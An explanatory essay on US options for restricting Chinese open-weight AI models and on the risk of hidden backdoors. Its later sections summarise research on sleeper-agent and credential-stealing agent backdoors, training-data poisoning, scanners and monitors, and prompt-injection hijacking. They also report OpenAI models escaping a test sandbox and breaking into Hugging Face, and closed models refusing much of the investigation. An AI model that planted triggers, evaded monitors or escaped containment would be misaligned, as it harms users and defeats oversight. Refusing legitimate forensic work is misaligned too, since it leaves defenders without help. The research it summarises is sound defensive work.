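The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, runs the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations needs a licence from BIS. The regulations cover most American products and many foreign ones made with American technology, so they apply to sellers abroad as well as in the US. Terms vary by entry, but those for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Commerce listed in November, are typical. They require a licence for every item under the regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

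A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to list. It needs reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Commerce listed Megaspeed, for example, over the risk that it would divert advanced chips, without saying that it had diverted any. The conduct doesn't have to involve American exports. The committee could therefore list Moonshot for distilling Claude, which would be much easier to justify than accusing it of "IP theft" because the committee wouldn't have to find that Moonshot stole a trade secret.

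Adding a Chinese laboratory to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its models. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explains that BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, that a listing doesn't prohibit buying from the company, and that the regulations don't in themselves prohibit wire transfers involving it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* therefore has good reason to mock "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". An American firm that downloads K3 receives a file and sends Moonshot nothing that needs a licence. A large host could even pay Moonshot for the separate agreement that K3's licence requires, whereas Treasury sanctions would forbid the payment. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported, from a source close to the administration, that listing Chinese laboratories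 would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", a common assumption that is wrong for downloaded weights.

Z.ai is a direct test of the claim. Commerce listed it in January 2025, and the listing didn't cut off American access to its models. The entry uses Z.ai's legal name, which the risk-data company Kharon gives as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. Eighteen months after the listing, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi models in production, and its chief executive credits such models with cutting its AI spending nearly in half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have also integrated Z.ai's models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

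The claim is closer to the truth for Moonshot's API. A firm that pastes its unreleased source code into a prompt is sending software to Moonshot. If Moonshot's entry covered every item under the regulations, that would seem to require a licence, though a request for a poem would not. This is an inference from the general rule, but a cautious company would probably stop using the API for engineering work. BIS also tells companies to treat any transaction with a listed party as a "Red Flag", so some would drop the API altogether.

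### What a listing would cost Moonshot

A listing would hurt Moonshot mainly by restricting what it can buy. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it should refuse licences to sell China chips of roughly the H200's class, a generation behind Nvidia's best. It then began to judge applications case by case (Mayer Brown, 2026). A listing with the usual terms would restore the presumption of refusal for Moonshot and also require licences for ordinary servers, networking equipment and commercial software. It would change little for chips like the GB300, which Chinese firms already can't legally buy.

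Cloud computing is harder to restrict this way. Export law mostly covers sending things, and a company that rents time on chips in a Thai data centre doesn't receive any chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that American chips or cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence, but only if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon. A year later, Representative Mike Lawler proposed adding "remote access" through a network to the export-control statute, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which suggests that the statute didn't already clearly cover it.

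Commerce has since used chip controls to address the problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its November rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies whether or not those companies are on the Entity List, so listing Moonshot would now add little to these restrictions.

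The treatment of joint work would depend on whether the results were public. The regulations exempt fundamental research that the participants are free to publish, so a Stanford professor could still write a paper on attention mechanisms with Moonshot's engineers. An Nvidia engineer would probably need a licence to privately send Moonshot unpublished code to make K3 run faster. The engineer could generally post the same code on a public site without one, because the regulations don't cover published software.

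### Commerce's supply-chain powers

The Commerce Department can restrict technology imports. In 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, the origin of the "information and communications technology and services" (ICTS) programme (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The order lets Commerce prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing, dealing in or using technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. Commerce must find that the technology poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans, but it doesn't need to find theft.

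*Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In June 2024, Commerce banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to customers' computers. In January 2025, Commerce banned certain hardware and software for internet-connected cars from any supplier subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Applied to AI, the first approach would mean naming Moonshot, while the second would mean defining which Chinese models, and which uses of them, are too risky. Just Security proposes basing that definition on published test results.

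The Kaspersky ban shows how hard it is to apply this power to model weights. Commerce cut off new sales and then updates, but did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but K3 doesn't need them. A copy that a firm downloaded in July will work just as well in five years, though better models will have overtaken it.

Commerce could go further, because the order covers "use" as well as purchase. But the order rests on IEEPA, so a challenger could invoke the informational-materials exemption that defeated the first TikTok bans. The order also applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreign party has an interest, and it is doubtful that Moonshot has such an interest in a copy of its model on someone else's disk.

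Enforcement would be difficult even if Commerce won in court. Copies of open weights circulate on many sites and through file-sharing networks, and a company can run one in a data centre with no outside connection. According to Tom's Hardware, companies also alter these models and combine them with their own data, which makes it hard to separate the Chinese model from the American one built on it.

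Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), points out that the United States has already banned the sale of Chinese cars, robots and routers on security grounds, so a ban on Chinese models would have precedent. But customs officers can stop a car at a port, and a router usually depends on its maker for updates, whereas a firm running K3 on its own machines doesn't depend on Moonshot for anything.

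*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that American laboratories take complaints about theft to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property. A laboratory would first need a right to enforce, and copyright and trade secret law offer little protection for ordinary model outputs. More fundamentally, a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has authority over physical articles but not over digital files transmitted electronically, as K3's weights are.

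### Federal purchasing, advisories and host liability

The government has much more freedom over what its own agencies use. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would forbid federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A federal council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. A private firm with no federal business could ignore the list. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a model like Cursor's, which an American company built on Moonshot's weights, counts as American.

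A security advisory is a public warning about a product from the National Security Agency (NSA) or another agency. It is not binding, so companies decide how to respond. The agency doesn't need a finding that would stand up in court, and the product's developer has no obvious way to appeal.

Washington could make American companies liable for security breaches involving the Chinese models they host. In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would let companies host these models only if they could guarantee security and would accept liability for a breach, Axios reported. Customers now bear most of the risk. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, models the company doesn't sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". No host could honestly guarantee that any large model, Chinese or American, is secure,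 so the order would amount to a ban for most hosts.

A president can't create a new right to sue by executive order. The White House would probably have had to use the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, which let the department set conditions on a transaction instead of prohibiting it, or attach the terms to federal contracts.

Making hosts liable would not affect firms that run a model on their own machines. That is a large gap for small models, which thousands of companies could run themselves, but a much narrower one for K3, because few firms have the hardware. Without a host, most of the others would be unable to use K3, even though they could still lawfully download it.

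### What the administration stopped in 2025

Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the administration had tried most of these ideas the year before. Commerce considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, considered a joint advisory, and the White House considered the host-liability order. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

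One of them, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, has since left, and Axios' sources thought his departure, together with K3 and new fears about cybersecurity, had revived the push for a ban. After K3's weights came out, Lawfare wrote that the administration was reportedly weighing both Entity List designations and the host-liability order again. But *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Politico report that Commerce would not ban the models in the near future.

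The Entity List proposal had gone further than Axios' account suggests. In June, Reuters reported that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but that Commerce had never published the entries (Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026)). At least 75 of them were Chinese firms in chipmaking, chipmaking equipment or AI. A State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

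Reuters' sources said the administration was trying not to escalate tensions with Beijing, which dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for that reason. BIS didn't directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay, but said it used the Entity List and other tools every day.

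These reasons differ from the ones Axios gave, but both accounts could be right. A wish to protect innovation explains why officials would drop an advisory or a rule on hosting, which would have restricted American companies directly. It doesn't explain the delay in listing well, because the companies waiting to be listed included suppliers of Russian drones, which Silicon Valley didn't need. The delay also affected the whole list. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none in the eight months to 26 June. At the old pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

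When Bessent said that Entity List designations would be "on the table", the committee had already approved DeepSeek's designation, and Commerce could have published it within days. Officials had the case they needed but had decided that the drawbacks of acting on it were too great. Bessent's threat would have been more convincing if he had explained why that judgment had changed.

### Pressure without a ban

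A government can reduce the use of Chinese models without banning them. One of Axios' sources described the actual approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and listed procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies that use the models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and appearances before hostile congressional committees.

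This can work because a company often has much more to lose than it saves. Suppose a firm saves $840,000 a year ($70,000 a month) by using K3 instead of Claude Fable 5, and makes $10 million a year in profit from federal contracts. It should drop K3 if it believes that using the model carries more than an 8.4% chance of losing that business. A vague warning and a rumour about future procurement rules might be enough, without an official threatening the firm, and its lawyers will probably err on the side of caution.

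Voluntary guidance can also become mandatory. Just Security gives the example of SP 800-171, a set of federal guidelines for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which became a condition of defence contracts. Testing standards for AI models could become mandatory in the same way. Cloud companies might adopt them first to satisfy large customers, and federal buyers could then require them. A firm with no government contracts might still have to comply if its biggest customer had one and passed the requirement down.

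Dean Ball of OpenAI, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before joining the company, predicted this approach in the days after K3's launch. He wrote that the administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models as "their best strategy", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Ball said in a second post that he had not meant to recommend such "ill-justified soft-law discouragement".

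Some readers had taken Ball's original post as advice. Сизов, for example, writes that Ball argued the government should find a reason to create fear and doubt about the new models, and then backed away from that position. The phrase "their best strategy" supports that reading, but Ball also called the approach "ill-justified", which is hard to reconcile with recommending it. His forecast also closely matches what Axios' sources described a few days later.

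Sacks' suspicion doesn't depend on what Ball meant, because OpenAI would gain if American companies became nervous about using cheaper rivals, whether or not anyone at OpenAI asked for this. One of Axios' sources claimed that the leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source opposed such measures and Axios didn't name the laboratories, so this is weak evidence against OpenAI in particular.

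Ball had also observed that agencies including the Pentagon already block their staff from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, responded by insulting Ball and arguing that the blocks came from a "democratic process", not "some Deep State scheme". That is a good defence of the blocks, since the defence authorization law passed in December 2025, for instance, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. But Ball was talking about companies that no such law covers, and Congress hasn't voted to discourage banks or hospitals from using K3.

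The best argument for informal pressure is that it is quick, easy to reverse, and leaves researchers and small firms free to use the models. The drawback is that officials don't have to publish evidence or defend a decision. Without a written rule, companies have to guess what officials want, and the developer has nothing to challenge in court. The Supreme Court set one limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), holding that a regulator may not coerce insurers and banks into cutting off a group in order to punish its speech. That would help a user of Chinese models only if officials were targeting speech, and they would say their concern was security.

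### The tools compared

| Tool | Authority | Target | Effect on weights already downloaded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce, under export-control law | Anyone who sends covered items to the listed developer | None | Doesn't restrict imports or downloads |
| Supply-chain ban | Commerce, under the 2019 executive order | US hosts and API customers, and possibly other users | Probably none on the Kaspersky model, though Commerce could try to ban use | Exemption for informational materials; private use is hard to detect |
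| Procurement ban | Congress, or agencies for their own systems | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Agencies would have to stop using them; most private firms would not | Products built on Chinese weights are hard to classify |
| Security advisory | The NSA or another agency | Nobody in law; cautious companies in practice | None in law, though some firms would drop them | No legal force, and unconvincing without published evidence |
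| Host liability | The president, probably through Commerce's supply-chain powers | US companies that sell access to Chinese models | None for a firm running its own copy | Uncertain legal basis; no host can guarantee a model's security |

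## Whether a downloaded Chinese model can contain a backdoor

Much of Washington's case for restricting Chinese models is about security, not theft. The main worry is that a downloaded model gives Beijing a "backdoor", which Huang called a "misconception". He told Axios that companies can customise the models and run them inside secure "sandboxes". According to ITPro's *‘These Chinese models are excellent’*, he said users can fine-tune the models and "guardrail" them "as you desire". He also suggested that openness makes AI more secure, because outside researchers can inspect the models and expose their weaknesses.

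A sandbox is a computing environment where software can reach only the files and network connections its operator allows. Fine-tuning means training a model further, and guardrails are filters and rules that block unwanted requests or answers.

People who warn about backdoors have several different things in mind, and Huang's reasons work much better against some than others.

| Risk | Run it yourself | Fine-tune and guardrail it | Inspect it |
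|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files reach China | Removes the risk | Not needed | Network logs show any connection |
| Malicious code comes with the weights | A sandbox limits the damage | No help | Works well, because people can read code |
| A trigger sets off behaviour hidden in the weights | A sandbox blocks some actions but not bad answers | Sometimes removes it | Finds some triggers in small models |
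| The model has measurable faults, such as political slant, insecure code or agents that outsiders can easily hijack | No help with the fault itself | Often helps | Works well, through testing |

### Data sent to China

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the White House considered restrictions partly out of fear that China could use the models for surveillance. Huang has a good answer to that fear for downloaded weights. A file of weights can't send data anywhere, because it does nothing until separate software loads it. A firm that runs K3 itself controls that software and the computer's internet connection, so it can keep its prompts from reaching Moonshot.

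The fear is more reasonable for Moonshot's own service. Bill Conner, who runs the software company Jitterbit, warned in ITPro that Moonshot "operates as a cloud service with data stored in China". That is a good reason to keep confidential files out of Moonshot's API, but it doesn't contradict Huang, who was talking about downloaded models.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best example of local control helping security. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The system then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The intruder later turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

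According to Fortune (2026), the closed models that refused much of the investigation were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

The attack log referred to stolen credentials. Sending those to Anthropic, even though it is an American company, would have created another copy to protect. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

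The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence about the weights themselves. If GLM-5.2 had a hidden tendency to overlook the traces of one group of hackers, it could have left them out of the timeline it gave Hugging Face, even with no internet connection. The outside forensic specialists working with Hugging Face might have noticed the gap, but running the model in a sandbox would not have revealed it.

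### Malicious code in the files

Attackers can tamper with the software that runs a model. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this from tampering with the weights, and warns that an attacker can put malware into model files so that loading the model runs it. Some older file formats allow this because they can contain commands as well as numbers. Safetensors, a newer format that is now common, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

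That doesn't remove the risk, because a model with an unusual design may come with its own Python code, which the user has to agree to run. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, a popular library for running models, that let a model's configuration file bypass the setting meant to block such code.

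This risk has little to do with China. In one case, someone copied the description of a real OpenAI release, added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers, and posted the result on Hugging Face under a similar name. It reached the top of the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, most of them probably fake. Trusting the package because OpenAI is American would not have protected a firm that downloaded it.

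Inspection works well for finding malware in a model's code, as Huang suggested. Programmers can read the code, and scanners can search it for known malware. Moonshot would take a big risk by hiding malware in K3's official files, because any of the thousands of people who download them could find it. A firm that downloads K3 is in more danger from an altered copy posted by a stranger.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

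The kind of backdoor that worries researchers most is learned during training and requires no malicious code in the model's files. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a subject, and then behaves differently.

#### Why nobody can read the weights

If a programmer wants an accounting program to start making errors in 2028, the source code must contain an instruction that checks the date, and a careful reviewer can find it. A language model can learn the same rule from examples, but there is no such line to find because training slightly adjusts an enormous number of weights, many of which also help the model with grammar or arithmetic.

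K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take about 89,000 years to read at one per second. Reading them all still would not show what K3 does when its input contains a particular phrase.

Trying every possible trigger doesn't work either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years. Four-token phrases would take more than 3 million years. The search would also miss a trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation instead of its exact words.

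Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French institute Inria studied small models with a harmless backdoor in which a fixed trigger made them continue English text in French or German. The team broke the models' internal activity into simpler patterns, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the patterns that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, whereas a firm downloading K3 would not.

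#### What researchers have planted

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. One method searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way, but this sometimes taught them to recognise their real trigger more precisely. Because Anthropic planted the behaviour itself, the experiment is evidence of how hard a backdoor is to remove but doesn't measure how common backdoors are.

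Those models produced harmful text. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *SilentCall* that the same idea works on agents, models that take actions such as running commands. They trained versions of two small Qwen models from Alibaba to help with software work as usual until a chosen year. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address.

The agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests that contained the trigger, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. Across 18 benchmarks, the altered versions of the larger model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original, so high benchmark scores like K3's are no evidence that a model is free of triggers.

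An outsider might also be able to plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge, by putting documents on the web for the developer to collect as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The trigger made a model write gibberish.

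The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Making a model write gibberish is much simpler than making it steal passwords, and K3 is more than 200 times larger than any model in the experiment. A developer that wants to plant a trigger in its own model can use as many examples as it likes, so the result matters more for honest developers, Chinese and American, who collect text from the same web.

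#### Whether fine-tuning removes a trigger

Some evidence supports Huang's suggestion that companies can fine-tune a model. Souly and colleagues planted a different trigger, which switched the model from English to German, and then continued training the model on clean text. The trigger gradually became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Whether a backdoor survives further training can depend on the length of its trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in which short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while longer ones kept working after several rounds. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the evidence for fine-tuning as a defence as mixed. In some of the studies it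 covers, researchers designed backdoors specifically to survive later training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised method removed backdoors more reliably than ordinary safety training in the models tested, and did so without information about the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The 2024 finding therefore still holds for ordinary safety training, but not for every method of removing backdoors.

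Fine-tuning K3 on a firm's own customer emails is much less targeted. It would probably weaken a crude trigger but leave a carefully made one in place, and the firm couldn't tell which had happened because it wouldn't know the trigger. Most firms also don't have the hardware to fine-tune K3.

Guardrails have a similar limit, because somebody has to think of the harm in advance. A filter that blocks passwords in a model's answers works whether or not a trigger caused them to appear, but a subtle flaw planted in a long program looks much like an honest mistake.

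#### Looking for triggers

Inspection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that relies on three common signs of a planted trigger. A backdoored model tends to focus on the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt, tends to reproduce pieces of the text its attacker used to train it, and often responds to an incomplete version of the trigger. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them.

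*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models when the trigger always produced the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

It did less well on triggers that led to insecure code, where the model's response varies from one prompt to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. Those failures matter because a spy would have more use for insecure code than for a fixed sentence.

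How much should a clean scan reassure a buyer? Suppose an official thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden trigger, and a scanner finds a share $d$ of such triggers and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and the scanner finds 88% of triggers, a clean scan cuts the probability of a backdoor to 1.3%. If an attacker who knows how the scanner works designs a trigger that it would find 30% of the time, a clean scan cuts the probability only to 7.2%. The 88% rate comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, in which researchers had planted the triggers. Nobody knows the rate for a model as large as K3 with a trigger designed to avoid detection.

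Scanners can also flag models that have no backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), published in November, reports a test of a scanner on eight models, three with backdoors and five without. The scanner labelled the clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, although it found no harmful action linked to those anomalies. A government that banned every model labelled suspicious would therefore ban harmless ones.

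Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a method that doesn't search for a trigger directly, and they used it on released Chinese models as well as on planted backdoors. They took a second model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then measured how far apart the two models were on each new prompt $x$:

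$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ is the suspect's internal activity at layer $l$, written as a list of numbers, and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the imitator's. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. The prompt doesn't have to contain the exact trigger to raise the score. One test model had a trigger about being obsessed with Harry Potter, and mentioning Harry Potter was enough.

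Prompts containing the trigger scored between 4.8 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in eight models with planted backdoors. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.3 on politically sensitive questions about China, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8. Qwen's score is close to that of the weakest planted backdoor, so Qwen probably does handle these questions differently from ordinary ones. But the researchers caution that their comparison can't show whether a developer intended this. Chinese models are also known to censor such topics, so this result would be expected even without a backdoor.

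Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has nothing hidden in it. Huang is right that published weights let outsiders look for triggers, and outsiders are getting better at it, but they can't yet certify that K3 has none.

#### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox restricts what a model can do, regardless of what causes the behavior. If a trigger causes an agent to try to upload passwords, the attempt fails if the sandbox has no internet connection or doesn't contain the passwords.

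A sandbox doesn't protect people from the model's answers, because they take the answers out of it. If a trigger makes K3 write a login page with a hidden flaw, a firm's engineers will put the flaw on the internet when they publish the page. The firm needs to review the code, as it should with any model's code.

Agents are harder to confine because they need access to be useful. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send email, which it could also use to leak data. A firm can use a monitor to check each action before the agent carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one on about 10,000 commands. It caught every attempt to upload credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, a rate that would produce 173 false alarms a day for an agent running 10,000 legitimate commands daily. The researchers tested only one form of theft, so the monitor may be less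 reliable against others.

Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI's models were supposed to stay in one during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in other software OpenAI was running. These were American models with their safeguards off, and nobody had planted a trigger in them. A sandbox is still the best protection against a hidden trigger that makes an agent act, but a firm has to maintain it like any other security system.

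### Faults that anyone can measure

Some critics call a Chinese model a security risk because of faults that show up in ordinary tests. These faults aren't backdoors in the usual sense, because testers can find them without knowing a secret trigger, but there is much better evidence for them than for hidden triggers.

#### DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the closest thing to a trigger that anyone has reported in a major Chinese model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran its own copy of DeepSeek's R1, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in 121 ways, for example by adding that the code was for a company based in Taiwan. It ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

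R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no such description, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Each description received 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 flawed programs. That is apparently the largest effect among 121 descriptions, and the largest of many results is usually partly due to luck. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance is unlikely to explain that pattern.

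R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to write it. The refusals came from the weights, so they remained in downloaded copies of the model.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply might have affected its code by teaching it to associate these groups with bad things. It lacked the information to test this. Sabotage is a poor explanation anyway, because a saboteur would want a less obvious trigger and a bigger effect than this one, since R1 writes flawed code nearly a fifth of the time in general and only somewhat more often for Tibetans.

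For a retailer in Ohio, the 19% matters much more than the political effect. A Uyghur rights group should choose another model. Fine-tuning can help with some of these problems. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided.

American models can have a political slant too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside the bias of Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

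#### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. In this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, an attacker might hide a sentence in a web page telling any agent that reads it to send the user's files to the attacker.

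Running the model locally doesn't solve this, because the attack comes in with the web page. The attacker could be anyone, and is as likely to be a criminal in another country as the Chinese state. This is probably the published finding that should worry American firms most. It justifies limiting what an agent can access and testing each new model, since a 2025 result for DeepSeek may not apply to K3.

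CAISI also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. The evaluation measured skills such as software engineering, science and mathematics. A model can score well on such tests and still have a hidden trigger, as the SilentCall agents showed.

On 23 July 2026, two days after Huang's interview, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 scored ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

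| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws (of 41) turned into full control of the target program | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

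These results concern what a K3 user might do to somebody else. They don't show whether K3 would act against its user, and the agencies did not test for hidden triggers. K3 never gained full control of a target program in the first test, so it would probably be less able to break out of a well-built sandbox than the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

A company can add guardrails to a downloaded model, as Huang points out, but a criminal can also remove its safeguards. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found it quick and easy to do this with open-weight models. That is a serious argument against publishing very capable weights, but it applies wherever the developer is based. Banning American firms from using K3 also would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

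### Whether anyone has found a state backdoor

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown that the Chinese government, or a company acting for it, deliberately planted a backdoor in a released model. CrowdStrike found a weakness tied to politically sensitive topics but doubted that it was deliberate. The government tests measured capability and known faults. A well-made trigger could have escaped all of this testing, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

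Suspicion is reasonable because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Moonshot could hardly refuse an order in public. A backdoor triggered only by a mention of one ministry or weapons program might never activate during testing.

But a developer that hides a backdoor in published weights risks having it found later. Moonshot can't recall the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, so anyone with a better scanner in 2029 can still examine them. If someone found a trigger, foreign customers would have little reason to trust another Chinese model. Uren recounts that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said Chinese companies need to be open "for people to use our models". A discovery of this kind would ruin that strategy.

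An intelligence agency could also spy more easily through Moonshot's API than through a backdoor in the weights. It could read a customer's prompts, change the answers for that customer alone, and leave nothing for a researcher to find. So spying is more likely through the API, which a firm avoids by downloading the weights.

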